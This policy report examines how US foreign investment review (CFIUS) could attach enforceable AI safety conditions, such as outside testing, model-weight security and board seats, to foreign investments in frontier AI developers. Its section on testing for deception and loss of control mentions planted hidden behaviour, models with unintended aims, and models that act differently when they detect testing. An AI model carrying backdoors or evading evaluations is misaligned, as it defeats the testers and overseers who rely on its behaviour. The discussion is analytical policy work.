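# Using foreign investment review to attach enforceable safety conditions to AI deals

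## How foreign investment review works and how a deal acquires conditions

In a foreign investment review, also called investment screening, a government examines a foreign purchase of all or part of a domestic business. The government can clear the deal, clear it with conditions, block it or force the buyer to sell. The US reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that the Treasury chairs. Its other voting members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office.

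A presidential order created CFIUS in 1975, but no statute yet let the government simply block a foreign purchase. Abdelhady, in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*, traces the change to 1987, when Fujitsu of Japan abandoned an American deal under fierce opposition. The deal's opponents complained that no law would have let the government block it, and Congress passed one in 1988.

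Congress wrote the power to attach conditions into statute in 2007. Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), for its *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), that the 1988 law contained no such power, so CFIUS at first relied on the government's general ability to sign contracts. A mitigation agreement is any binding set of terms that addresses a national security risk from a deal, whether the parties negotiate it or CFIUS imposes it. GAO counted about five in force at the end of 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234.

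AI companies have made safety promises that no authority can enforce as such. Breaching a mitigation agreement, by contrast, can lead to a fine, a court order or a reopened review. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) might therefore take on enforceable safety duties as a condition of a foreign investment deal.

### Three kinds of safety obligation

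Evaluation access allows outside testers to examine a model, its safeguards and its documentation to look for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. It is meant to prevent a developer from releasing a model, or using it internally, before anyone outside the company has checked what it can do.

Security standards require a developer to protect its systems and above all its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The standards are meant to stop foreign states, criminals or insiders from tampering with the systems or stealing the weights, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government must treat this protection as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business judgement.

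Governance seats are board seats or comparable posts held by government-approved people who have a duty to uphold the agreement. They are meant to ensure that someone is in a position to object if a company's leadership tries to drop its safety obligations under commercial or investor pressure. CFIUS already uses such board members, called security directors, to keep company decisions in line with a mitigation agreement. It expects them to act as they reasonably believe the national security interest requires, and to be available to officials without other company representatives present.

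Existing practice comes close to two of these obligations. CFIUS lists measures it used in 2025, including segregated computer networks, limits on access to systems and facilities, operations that must stay in the United States, independent audits, and approved security officers, directors and board observers. Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is not on the list. The list gives only examples, and the law keeps most case material confidential, so the omission is weak evidence that no agreement has contained such a term. Still, a negotiator would have no public CFIUS example to copy.

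CFIUS examines only a deal's effect on national security, and its conditions must address a risk that the deal creates. Security standards fit that purpose fairly well, since a foreign shareholder with inside access can make theft easier. Evaluation access fits less well, because a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen is just as dangerous without foreign shareholders.

### From filing to decision

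Suppose a foreign fund agrees to buy a stake in an AI developer and take a board seat. Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but some deals, such as certain investments in critical technology, require one. The parties can submit a declaration, a short form of generally no more than five pages, and CFIUS then has 30 days to respond. It may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot decide based on the declaration alone. In 2025, CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 declarations and asked for a full notice for 36.

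A notice is the longer form, and its review takes longer. The parties usually submit a draft first. If they stipulate that the deal is a covered transaction, meaning one that CFIUS has the legal power to review, CFIUS must comment on the draft within ten business days. Once CFIUS accepts the formal notice, the U.S. Code allows 45 days for the review. The Director of National Intelligence has the first 30 of those days to analyse the threat the deal poses.

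If concerns remain, CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 more days. It also investigates deals that would give a foreign government control, unless senior officials determine that the deal will not impair national security. In extraordinary circumstances, CFIUS can extend the investigation once, by 15 days, as it did for eight notices in 2025. A case on one notice can therefore take up to 105 days before it reaches the president.

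Negotiation over terms has no separate period and must fit inside those days. An agency with relevant expertise works alongside the Treasury. Parties have three business days to answer questions about a notice and two for a declaration, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Treasury Amendments to CFIUS Procedures and Enforcement Authorities* (2024). Until late 2024, they had no deadline for responding to proposed terms. *A Stronger CFIUS* (2024), from the law firm Venable, reports that CFIUS may now set one of no fewer than three business days. Three days is manageable for a clause on who may enter a building, but it is very little time for one on how outsiders may probe an unreleased model, which tools they get and who sees the results. A developer or an agency that wanted such terms would need to draft them beforehand.

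Parties often get more time by withdrawing their notice and refiling it, which restarts the clock. CFIUS has to approve the withdrawal. Parties withdrew 61 notices from 2025, all but three after an investigation had begun, and refiled 51. CFIUS reports that in most instances it had told the parties that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Lapses in government funding pause the clock, and for some cases from 2025 the pauses totaled more than 120 days.

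A case can then end in three ways. CFIUS can clear the deal, with or without a mitigation agreement. The parties can withdraw and abandon the deal. Or CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, because CFIUS can suspend a pending deal during its review but cannot prohibit one. The president has 15 days to announce a decision. To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act to impair national security and judge that other laws, apart from emergency economic powers, are inadequate. Under the U.S. Code, courts cannot review those findings.

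HieFo's purchase of chip assets from EMCORE ended in the third way. HieFo, a Delaware company allegedly under Chinese control, bought the assets in April 2024. They included a semiconductor plant and cost $2.92 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). HieFo notified CFIUS only after officials had found the deal through their own search for unreported transactions, according to *CFIUS Strikes Again*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

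Although the price was small, CFIUS investigated the purchase and identified security risks, and on 2 January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the assets. HieFo had 180 days to do so unless CFIUS extended the period, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026). The order also immediately barred HieFo from giving outsiders access to the assets, their technical information or their computer systems without CFIUS approval. The order came about twenty months after the purchase because the statutory time limits start only when CFIUS accepts a notice or opens a review itself.

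Clearance gives the parties a safe harbour. CFIUS and the president will not review the same deal again unless, for example, someone gave CFIUS false information or materially breached the mitigation agreement. If a developer trains a far more capable model two years after clearance, the new model alone would not let CFIUS reopen the case, so any duty meant to cover future models has to be in the agreement from the start.

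### When CFIUS can set terms, and in what form

The U.S. Code gives CFIUS power to set terms in three situations. The most familiar is clearance, in which the parties accept terms that resolve the security concern and the deal goes ahead. CFIUS must first conclude that the terms will work and that officials can verify and monitor compliance. Officials told GAO that mitigation agreements generally have no end date, although agencies must review them periodically and end or amend those that a threat no longer justifies.

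Interim protections apply when the parties have completed a deal that CFIUS is still examining. They limit the risk until CFIUS finishes or the president decides. In an AI case, they could keep a new investor's engineers from accessing model weights.

Finally, CFIUS can set terms for safely unwinding a deal that the parties abandon, because they may already have shared information or moved assets. Treasury officials told GAO that most terms on uncleared deals have a defined end or need less ongoing supervision. Lasting safety obligations would therefore have to come through clearance, when the company wants the government's approval and so has a reason to agree.

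The terms can take several legal forms. The most comprehensive is the national security agreement, which the deal parties and government agencies sign. A letter of assurance is a written commitment from the company. CFIUS can also issue an order or impose conditions without the parties' agreement. Conditions can appear in routine paperwork too. In 2025 the Treasury attached them to letters approving the withdrawal of five notices. The choice of form matters less than it may seem, because the statute provides civil penalties for violating an agreement, a condition or an order.

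### How often deals acquire conditions

Most deals pass without conditions. CFIUS reviewed or assessed 347 covered transactions in 2025 (207 notices and 140 declarations) and investigated 114 of the notices. It adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 of the notices, about 12 percent. Fifteen of these deals were cleared under a mitigation agreement, seven were abandoned, and three involved interim measures.

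CFIUS also reports that parties abandoned seven deals, either because it could find no terms that would resolve the risk or because they refused the terms it proposed. Parties dropped another three for commercial reasons. Seven is a high number compared with the fifteen deals that CFIUS cleared with conditions, so a deal is far from certain to go through once CFIUS has found a serious risk. A government that added demanding safety terms would presumably lose some deals that it could otherwise have cleared.

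The 25 do not include two presidential orders to divest. These appear to be the HieFo order and the July 2025 order against Suirui International's purchase of Jupiter Systems, the two cited in the law firm Paul, Weiss's *Order Requires Chinese Acquirer to Divest From US Technology Company*. Such orders are rare. From 2016 to 2025, there were nine presidential decisions and 2,263 notices.

Clearance with conditions has become less common. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) supplies the earlier counts of these clearances in the table below. The law firm gives 239 notices for 2023 and the official table gives 233, but conditional clearances are about 15 percent of notices on either figure.

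| Year | Notices | Cleared with mitigation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286 | 41 | 14% |
| 2023 | 233 | 35 | 15% |
| 2024 | 209 | 16 | 8% |
| 2025 | 207 | 15 | 7% |

These shares understate how often a deal ends up with conditions, because a deal that the parties withdraw and refile counts more than once. Excluding the 51 notices from 2025 that the parties later refiled leaves 156, and the fifteen mitigated clearances make up almost a tenth of those. The figures also cover every industry. CFIUS publishes no separate mitigation rate for AI companies, whose technology may well attract more scrutiny than the average target's.

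The drop came between 2023 and 2024, before the present administration took office, and Dechert finds no proof that policy caused it. The number of notices with any kind of measure was 25 in both 2024 and 2025. Policy since then has nonetheless turned against long agreements. In the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), President Trump promised to stop using complex and open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, and added that agreements in general should consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time".

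An AI developer could meet that preference by moving its model weights onto a segregated network by a set date. A right to test each new model fits that preference less well, because the developer would have to allow testing for as long as it keeps training models.

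## Deciding whether an AI deal can be reviewed

CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal only if the deal is a covered transaction. Whether it qualifies depends on who the investor is, whether the investor gains control, what the target company does, and which rights come with the stake. A small investment can qualify even when a much larger one does not.

### The jurisdiction test

The investor must be a foreign person. The term covers foreign citizens, governments and companies, and any entity that one of them can control, according to Latham & Watkins' *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025). The US branch of a Japanese company is therefore a foreign person. An American investment fund with foreign clients generally is not, if none of those clients can control it.

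CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the business does. Even a minority stake counts as control if it brings a significant ability to influence important company matters.

When an investment would not give a foreign investor control of a US company, CFIUS can review it only if the company develops critical technology (which includes many export-controlled products), owns, operates or supplies critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. Lawyers call such a company a TID US business, after technology, infrastructure and data.

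The investor must also get at least one of three rights: access to material nonpublic technical information, a board or board observer seat, or a say in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. The size of the stake does not matter at this step, so CFIUS can review a fund's purchase of 1 percent of a TID business if the fund gets an observer seat. It cannot review a 15 percent purchase that comes with none of these rights, unless the stake amounts to control.

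A frontier developer would probably count as a TID business even if none of its technology were critical, because people tell chatbots about their health and money, and a company that keeps those records may qualify through its data. The regulations limit which data count, so whether a company qualifies this way depends on what it collects.

CFIUS cannot review non-controlling investments by "excepted investors", which have close ties to Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom. An investor must meet several tests to qualify, including that at least three-quarters of its directors and board observers come from those countries or the United States. If a qualifying Canadian pension fund took a non-controlling stake in an American AI developer, along with a board seat, CFIUS would have no power over the deal.

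Many cases are less clear than these. CFIUS is the first to decide whether it has jurisdiction, and courts give it considerable deference, so Latham & Watkins advise parties in close cases to assume that CFIUS has jurisdiction.

### When the parties must file

Filing is mandatory in two situations, both involving a TID business. The parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal.

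One trigger applies when an investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID business and a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. Sovereign wealth funds easily meet the 49 percent threshold, but a 25 percent voting stake in a frontier developer would be unusually large.

The other trigger depends on export controls. It applies when the target makes or develops a critical technology that it would need US government authorisation to export to the investor, or to anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the voting rights in the investor. The same technology may need a licence for one country but not another, so the filing requirement can depend on the investor's nationality. Parties need not file if the technology qualifies for certain licence exceptions, including one for encryption products.

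Parties that fail to make a mandatory filing risk a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $10 billion investment, the maximum would be $10 billion.

Whether an AI developer meets the export trigger has depended heavily on how the Commerce Department classifies model weights. In January 2025 the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added entry 4E091 to the export control list for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

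Four months later, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO decided in May 2026 that this announcement was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the control on weights was still legally in effect. On 19 November 2026, BIS removed the entry along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

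A foreign investor that got board or information rights at a developer in 2025 or most of 2026 may therefore have had to file because of a control that Commerce had promised not to enforce. Entry 4E091 no longer requires a filing for new deals of this kind, but the developer's other technology, such as advanced chip designs, still could.

In June 2026, Commerce showed that it could also control a model without a list entry. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. The letter cited the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called the step novel because Commerce had previously sought to control weights but never a model itself, and had long held that remote use of software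 is not an export.

Emerging technologies under export control can count as critical technology, so the letter arguably brought back the duty to file for foreign investments in Anthropic. If so, the duty soon ended, because Commerce withdrew the controls (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could later publish a general control for models above some technical threshold. That would probably make filing mandatory again for investors from any country to which exports needed a licence.

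CFIUS can open a review without a filing, so the loss of entry 4E091 did not remove its jurisdiction over developers, but it did weaken the guarantee of advance warning. If the parties do not have to file, CFIUS may first examine a deal after it closes. By then the investor may already have seen technical information, and conditions cannot undo that disclosure.

### Foreign stakes in frontier developers

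Foreign governments' investment funds already own stakes in the leading American developers. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. GIC (2026) lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, and Temasek, which the Singaporean government owns, among the round's other significant investors. All three are foreign persons, and neither Singapore nor the United Arab Emirates is an excepted state.

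None of these investors is likely to control Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can generally elect a majority of the board. Other shareholders would share the remaining 49.9 percent of general votes, so an investor would need just over half of those to reach the 25 percent at which a government-owned fund must file.

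CFIUS's power to review these stakes therefore depends on smaller rights, so a list of the investors in a round is not enough to show whether it can review them. For example, a side agreement that gave MGX an observer seat would probably let CFIUS review its investment, but ordinary shares with no special rights would not.

The same uncertainty applies to other well-known stakes. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is a major shareholder in OpenAI. It is a foreign person and Japan is not an excepted state, but no government owns SoftBank, so only the export trigger could oblige it to file. The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, has invested in Anthropic and in Elon Musk's xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, has also invested in xAI. For all three investors, jurisdiction would depend on any board, information or decision rights that came with the shares.

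Outsiders also cannot infer from silence that nobody filed, because CFIUS generally must keep even the existence of a filing confidential. CFIUS does publish totals by country. In 2025 it reviewed eight filings by Emirati investors for critical technology companies, one by Qatari investors and one by Saudi investors. These totals include every kind of critical technology and count refiled deals again. They would also omit a filing for a developer that CFIUS regarded only as a holder of sensitive data. The totals allow for very few Qatari or Saudi filings over AI developers as critical technology companies that year, but they cannot rule one out.

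Ownership is even harder to trace at SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senators Warren and Kim cited reports that Chinese investors had bought SpaceX shares through offshore companies (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They wrote that investors used entities in the British Virgin Islands or the Cayman Islands to put money into American funds run by Western private equity firms. Under the test, such a fund can count as a domestic investor if its manager is American, even when much of its money is Chinese.

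The senators asked whether any of these investments were covered transactions. They also acknowledged that no public information showed how large Chinese investors' stakes in SpaceX were or whether those investors had any influence over the company. Both matter because CFIUS would have no jurisdiction over a few passive shares, even if their owner had worked hard to hide them.

### Structuring a deal to avoid review

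The simplest way to avoid review is to sell the investor a small stake that carries few rights. CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a stake of 10 percent or less that is solely for passive investment, meaning that the investor does not intend to exercise control and gets no technical information or governance rights beyond voting its shares. This exclusion can cover an investment of tens of billions of dollars in a frontier developer.

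Developers already have suitable shares to offer. Anthropic has a class of non-voting stock, which it says is held mainly by "strategic business partners". If a foreign fund accepted such stock with no side agreement, it would share in the company's profits, but CFIUS could not review the deal.

Convertible notes, which begin as loans and later turn into shares, can delay CFIUS review. CFIUS generally cannot review a loan unless the loan gives the lender financial or governance rights like those of a shareholder, or an imminent default could give the lender control of a US business. A foreign investor could therefore fund a developer as a lender for some time without review. If the notes then converted into shares with a board seat, CFIUS could have jurisdiction, but the developer would already have spent the money.

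A foreign company might instead license a developer's technology and hire its researchers, which would get it much of what a buyer wants without buying the company. It would still risk a review, because CFIUS may regard a collection of assets, such as contracts and intellectual property, as a US business. CFIUS would find it much harder to treat an ordinary licence combined with individual job offers as an acquisition. Export controls may also apply to the technology.

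Compute leases let a foreign company support a developer without investing in it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. A foreign company leasing out compute on that scale could have real influence over a developer that needed its chips. But it would still be a supplier, and a supply contract alone does not give CFIUS jurisdiction over the customer.

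CFIUS could review a foreign takeover of an existing American data centre business, though any conditions would bind the data centre and its new owner. A foreign investor that built a data centre from scratch would usually avoid review, because CFIUS generally has no power over businesses that did not exist before the investment. Latham & Watkins warn against relying heavily on this exclusion, since investors often assemble contracts and other assets before a business formally starts.

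Chinese companies renting American chips are a separate problem, which Commerce has begun to address through export controls. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. CFIUS plays no part in this licensing. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before the rule, US export controls had not stopped data centres from selling such access.

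### The search for unfiled deals

CFIUS also looks for deals that the parties did not report. It draws on tips, news reports, commercial databases, classified intelligence and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 it identified thousands of potential cases and investigated 90. Treasury opened official inquiries into 62 transactions and requested filings for nine. In two more cases, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before any formal request.

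Only a small fraction of the possible cases thus led to a filing. This is not necessarily a sign of failure, because thousands of foreign investments are harmless or outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, and a crude database search will pick up many of them. The figures also cover the whole economy and do not show how many of the nine requests involved AI.

Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said in June 2026 that AI was "top of mind" and that data centres were a concern as well as the technology itself, according to MLex (2026). Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) predicts that the committee will pay particular attention to AI infrastructure. The law firm also expects harder technical questions from a new Treasury office whose scientists and engineers can check a company's description of its technology.

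The largest AI deals, however, are easy to detect, because newspapers report multibillion-dollar funding rounds within hours. But officials cannot learn from the news whether the investor also got technical information or an observer seat, so they may have to ask the parties for the contracts. Small purchases through layers of offshore funds are much harder to find.

Parties can be penalised for failing to make a mandatory filing, but there is little recent public record of this happening. CFIUS formally found two breaches of the mandatory filing rules in 2025, but Kirkland & Ellis note that it disclosed no penalties for that year. If a deal has no safe harbour, the buyer can be ordered to sell long after closing, as HieFo was, and this risk may be a bigger deterrent. An investor with valuable rights in a developer may therefore prefer to file voluntarily, even at the risk of conditions.

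### The Known Investor Program

The Known Investor Program would make CFIUS reviews easier for investors the committee already trusts. The programme stems from the America First Investment Policy, in which President Trump called for a fast-track process for investors from allied and partner countries. Treasury announced the plan in May 2025, ran a pilot and asked for public comments in February 2026, according to Gibson Dunn (2026).

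Under the proposed programme, an investor would give CFIUS detailed information about itself before it had a particular deal to report. CFIUS could then spend less time on the investor's ownership and background when the investor filed. Pillsbury (2026) found that the programme would require much more information than a normal filing, and expects it to benefit mainly frequent filers from countries that CFIUS regards as low-risk.

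According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the proposed criteria focus on the investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries. They do not formally limit the programme to named countries, so a Gulf or Singaporean sovereign fund with a long record of filings might qualify, although its dealings with China could count against it.

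An investor's membership in the Known Investor Program would not change the jurisdiction test. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the programme is voluntary, guarantees no particular outcome and removes no duty to file. It could help officials secure safety conditions, because if they already knew the investor, they could use more of the review period to examine the developer and negotiate terms. But it could also make conditions harder to secure, because investors will join in the hope of quick approval, and a request for lengthy safety obligations would defeat much of their reason for joining.

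### How much of the frontier CFIUS can reach

CFIUS has its best opportunity to act when an American developer sells a new stake to a foreign investor that wants a board seat, technical cooperation or a say in decisions. Any of the large independent developers could do such a deal. CFIUS has much less power over Google and Meta, which are public companies and can pay for AI research from their existing businesses. It has no power over a Chinese developer with no US business, or over a funding round in which every investor is American or every foreign investor is passive.

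Even a developer that likes foreign money has little reason to accept conditions if it can raise the same sum on passive terms. Anthropic is in an especially strong position to refuse them. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Of the six firms that led its May 2026 round, only GIC was foreign. A stock market listing would give it another source of money, mostly from shareholders whose only say is their vote.

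Anthropic also needs a lot of money. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Revenue may cover much of that, but a fall in sales or share prices could make large foreign investors more important to the company and let them demand more. A developer with less cash and fewer willing American backers would have less choice of investors from the start. So the companies most likely to accept binding conditions may be those that most need the money, whether or not their models are the most dangerous.

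A government using these deals for safety would also have to watch how its demands changed the way they were structured. If giving a sovereign fund a board seat meant years of outside testing, the developer could instead offer the fund non-voting shares at a lower price. The fund would lose its influence, which might reduce the security risk, but the developer would take on no safety obligations.

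## Linking a safety condition to the American legal test

CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal it reviews only if they meet a legal test. A requirement to deny a foreign investor access to model weights easily passes. It is much harder to justify requiring a company to test every new model for dangerous behaviour, and such a condition might remain in force only because those who could challenge it chose not to.

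### What the statute requires

The U.S. Code (2018) lets CFIUS negotiate or impose terms to mitigate a national security risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". The link between a condition and such a risk is called the nexus. CFIUS can bind any party to the deal, so it can place duties on the American developer as well as the foreign investor.

A rough way to check for a nexus is to ask whether the danger would be just as great if the parties called off the deal. If so, the deal probably did not cause it. But a deal can also make an existing danger worse, and most arguments for safety conditions depend on showing that it does.

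The Code leaves "national security" largely undefined. CFIUS can consider effects on critical technology and infrastructure, among many other factors, and can add its own. But it has no authority to apply the wider "national interest" or "economic security" tests that some other countries use, according to O'Melveny's *A New Paradigm for CFIUS* (2025). A model that could help attackers shut down a power grid plainly raises a national security concern, but connecting that concern to the investor is hard.

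CFIUS must also determine that other laws do not give the government adequate authority to deal with the risk. Export controls count as other laws for this purpose, but emergency economic powers do not. The Code states this limit only for the president's power to block a deal. *Executive Order 11858*, as amended in 2008, applies it to mitigation agreements. A president could therefore probably relax the limit for agreements without Congress, but could not remove the nexus requirement that way.

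The order also requires an agency to give CFIUS a written statement of the risk, and of the measures it believes are "reasonably necessary", before it proposes terms to the parties. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the terms cannot make a company promise to obey existing law. Agencies cannot offer CFIUS approval in exchange for a separate contract. The Commerce Department, for example, could not offer to drop its objections to a deal if the developer signed a testing contract outside the CFIUS process, and CFIUS could not use its own powers to enforce such a contract. Any testing duty therefore has to be in the mitigation agreement and meet the legal test for its terms.

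Finally, the terms must resolve the security concern, so CFIUS considers whether they are reasonably calculated to be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. A vague promise to develop AI responsibly would fail all three tests. A duty to give named testers access to a model 30 days before release would do better, since officials could check whether the testers received access. Monitoring also depends on the government's capacity, and GAO found in 2024 that CFIUS had no documented processes for enforcing and reviewing its agreements.

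### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS has to justify its terms with a risk analysis that covers threat, vulnerability and consequence and includes credible evidence of the risk. As CFIUS defines them, the threat is a foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. The vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the American business exposes the country to harm. The consequence is the harm that could reasonably result if the foreign person exploited that vulnerability.

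Suppose a Gulf sovereign fund wants a stake in a frontier developer and a technical partnership with it. To assess the threat, CFIUS would ask whether the fund or its government might pass technology to China, and whether it could. It would then ask whether the fund's engineers could reach the model weights, and what a foreign military could do with them. CFIUS considers the investor and the target together. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, give the example of an investor that is harmless when buying a fashion company but needs more scrutiny when buying a cybersecurity company.

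The definition of threat is a serious obstacle for AI safety conditions because it requires a foreign person who might do something harmful. If a model deceives its developer because of a flaw in training, no foreign person has done anything. The definition of consequence has the same limit, since it covers only harm from a threat actor exploiting a weakness. An accident therefore does not fit the analysis, however severe. A negotiator has to show how the investor could cause the danger, worsen it or take advantage of it.

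In July 2026, CFIUS published a matrix of eight common types of risk, with sample conditions. The matrix does not mention AI, but several of its categories could apply to an AI developer. Technology transfer covers the loss of sensitive know-how, and cybersecurity covers the introduction or exploitation of weaknesses in computer systems. Product integrity covers the risk that a foreign person might alter or degrade a product the government needs for critical national security missions.

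The matrix's sample conditions include periodic source code reviews and testing, and a duty to keep existing design and development processes. The matrix is illustrative and not binding, but a negotiator could cite it to show that CFIUS accepts repeated technical testing as a type of condition, even though testing software for security flaws differs greatly from testing whether a model can help with bioweapons.

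### Protecting model weights

Keeping model weights away from the investor is the easiest safety obligation to defend. The deal gives a foreign person a relationship with the developer, and the weights are valuable and easy to copy, so barring the investor's access to them addresses the risk directly. Segregated systems and access restrictions are among CFIUS's standard tools.

The nexus here is strong, though a developer could reply that the investor is getting only a board seat and has no route to the weights. That might narrow the term but would rarely defeat it, because a director can ask for briefings and favour technical partnerships. If the developer replies instead that export controls already prevent the transfer, that argument is weaker now that Commerce has removed its list entry for model weights. CFIUS also treats technology transfer as a standard category of risk despite decades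 of export controls, so it evidently does not consider them adequate in every case.

Protecting weights from any thief is a wider duty, and the case for it is that an investor's government might send hackers instead of using the investor's own staff. A director's knowledge of the company's systems and personnel could help those hackers, and the developer may be unable to tell them from any others. A defence that works only against people who openly represent the investor would therefore be nearly useless.

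One objection is that criminals and foreign intelligence services were trying to steal model weights before the investor arrived and would continue if it left. This objection is strongest when the investor comes from a close ally and the proposed defences are aimed at China. If the investor were Japanese, for example, CFIUS would have to explain why its shareholding made Chinese theft more likely.

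The link between a safety condition and the legal test is fairly strong for security measures that protect against the investor's government as well as everyone else. It becomes moderate or weak as the measures become more expensive and less related to anything the investor could do. For example, CFIUS could use the risk from one potential thief to justify a term barring access by "any unauthorised person", even though the term would protect against all thieves.

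### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Government testing for cyber or biological capabilities has a reasonable basis if the investor will get special access to the models. For example, the investor's data centres might host them, or its engineers might receive versions without the usual safeguards. CFIUS cannot judge the consequences of a leak without knowing what a model can do, and each new model may be able to do more. It could therefore require testing before the investor gets access to each new model, and set tighter restrictions on more dangerous models.

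This argument applies only to models that the investor can access in ways the public cannot. If the worry is that an ordinary customer could get help making a pathogen, the risk does not depend on the investor. Supporters of testing might answer that a foreign shareholder could use its influence to press for weaker safeguards. CFIUS would then need credible evidence that this investor might do so in a way that harmed national security. A foreign investor that only wanted faster growth would be hard to distinguish from an American one.

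A more ambitious argument is that if foreign capital pays for a larger training run, the dangers of the resulting model are a result of the deal. But this reasoning would allow CFIUS to regulate almost anything a company did with foreign money, and it would still leave CFIUS without a foreign person who might misuse the model. The developer could also say that it would have raised the money elsewhere, which is plausible for a company with as many willing investors as Anthropic. The argument is unlikely to persuade a court.

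The nexus for capability testing is therefore moderate when the tests govern the investor's access, and weak when they apply to every public release.

### Testing for deception and loss of control

The most promising argument for requiring tests of deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour is the risk of sabotage. An investor that supplied engineers, training data or computing infrastructure could try to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, such as writing insecure code for American government users. This risk would fit the product integrity category if agencies relied on the model for important security work. Tests for planted deception could also help detect deception that arose by accident, because some of the signs are the same.

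But an investor with no role in training has no obvious way to plant anything in the model. The remaining danger is that ordinary training produces a model with aims its developer did not intend. CFIUS's definition of threat excludes this type of accident.

The requirement that terms be effective is also a problem. No test can yet show reliably that a model has no hidden aims, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An agreement could avoid this difficulty by requiring the developer to provide access and run specified tests, rather than prove that the model is safe. Officials could verify compliance with those terms. But the Code requires the security concern to be resolved, and it would be harder to argue that the tests did this.

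The link to the legal test is moderate when the investor is involved in training the model and the government depends on it. In the more common case of a financial investor, the link is very weak, weaker than for cyber or biological testing, because the case raises no question about what the investor might gain access to.

### Delaying a release

A duty to delay release is the hardest obligation to justify. Its supporters could argue that testing is of little use if the developer can release the model before the results arrive, and that release may be irreversible, particularly if the developer publishes the weights.

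These are good reasons to want a delay, but they do not connect the delay to the investor. The developer could release the same model on the same day if the deal collapsed. CFIUS can suspend the deal during a review, but that power does not extend to the company's products. Supply assurance, one of the categories in its matrix, is even meant to keep products available to the government.

A developer might also object on free speech grounds. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the Institute for Law and AI, notes that in the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as prior restraints on speech. It suggests that restrictions on model weights may be easier to defend, because weights control what a computer does and humans cannot read them.

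The nexus is very weak for a general delay but would be much stronger for a delay that applied only to the investor. For instance, CFIUS could bar the developer from installing a new model in the investor's data centres until testers had finished. The developer could still sell the model to everyone else in the meantime.

### How far consent can stretch the test

A weak legal basis for a safety condition matters less if nobody challenges the condition in court. A developer that signs a mitigation agreement to get its deal approved has little reason to sue over it soon afterwards. Outsiders usually cannot see the agreement and would struggle to show that it harmed them. To buy U.S. Steel, Nippon Steel agreed to invest $11 billion and give the government a share with veto rights, although the law firm O'Melveny regards such terms as arguably outside the scope of national security.

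However, consent does not enlarge CFIUS's powers, because the Code applies the same limits to terms that the parties accept as to terms that CFIUS imposes. A developer that signed a broad testing duty could still argue, when it faced a penalty years later, that CFIUS had no power to require the duty. The government would reply that the developer had accepted the benefits of clearance. Courts have had few chances to rule on CFIUS's authority (Brower and Weigel, 2025, *Are CFIUS Decisions Legally Vulnerable?*), so neither side could be confident of winning.

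The parties also negotiate under pressure. CFIUS may reject their notice if they miss the deadline for responding to proposed terms, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). But CFIUS's leverage is limited, because the parties can abandon the deal if the terms make it no longer worthwhile.

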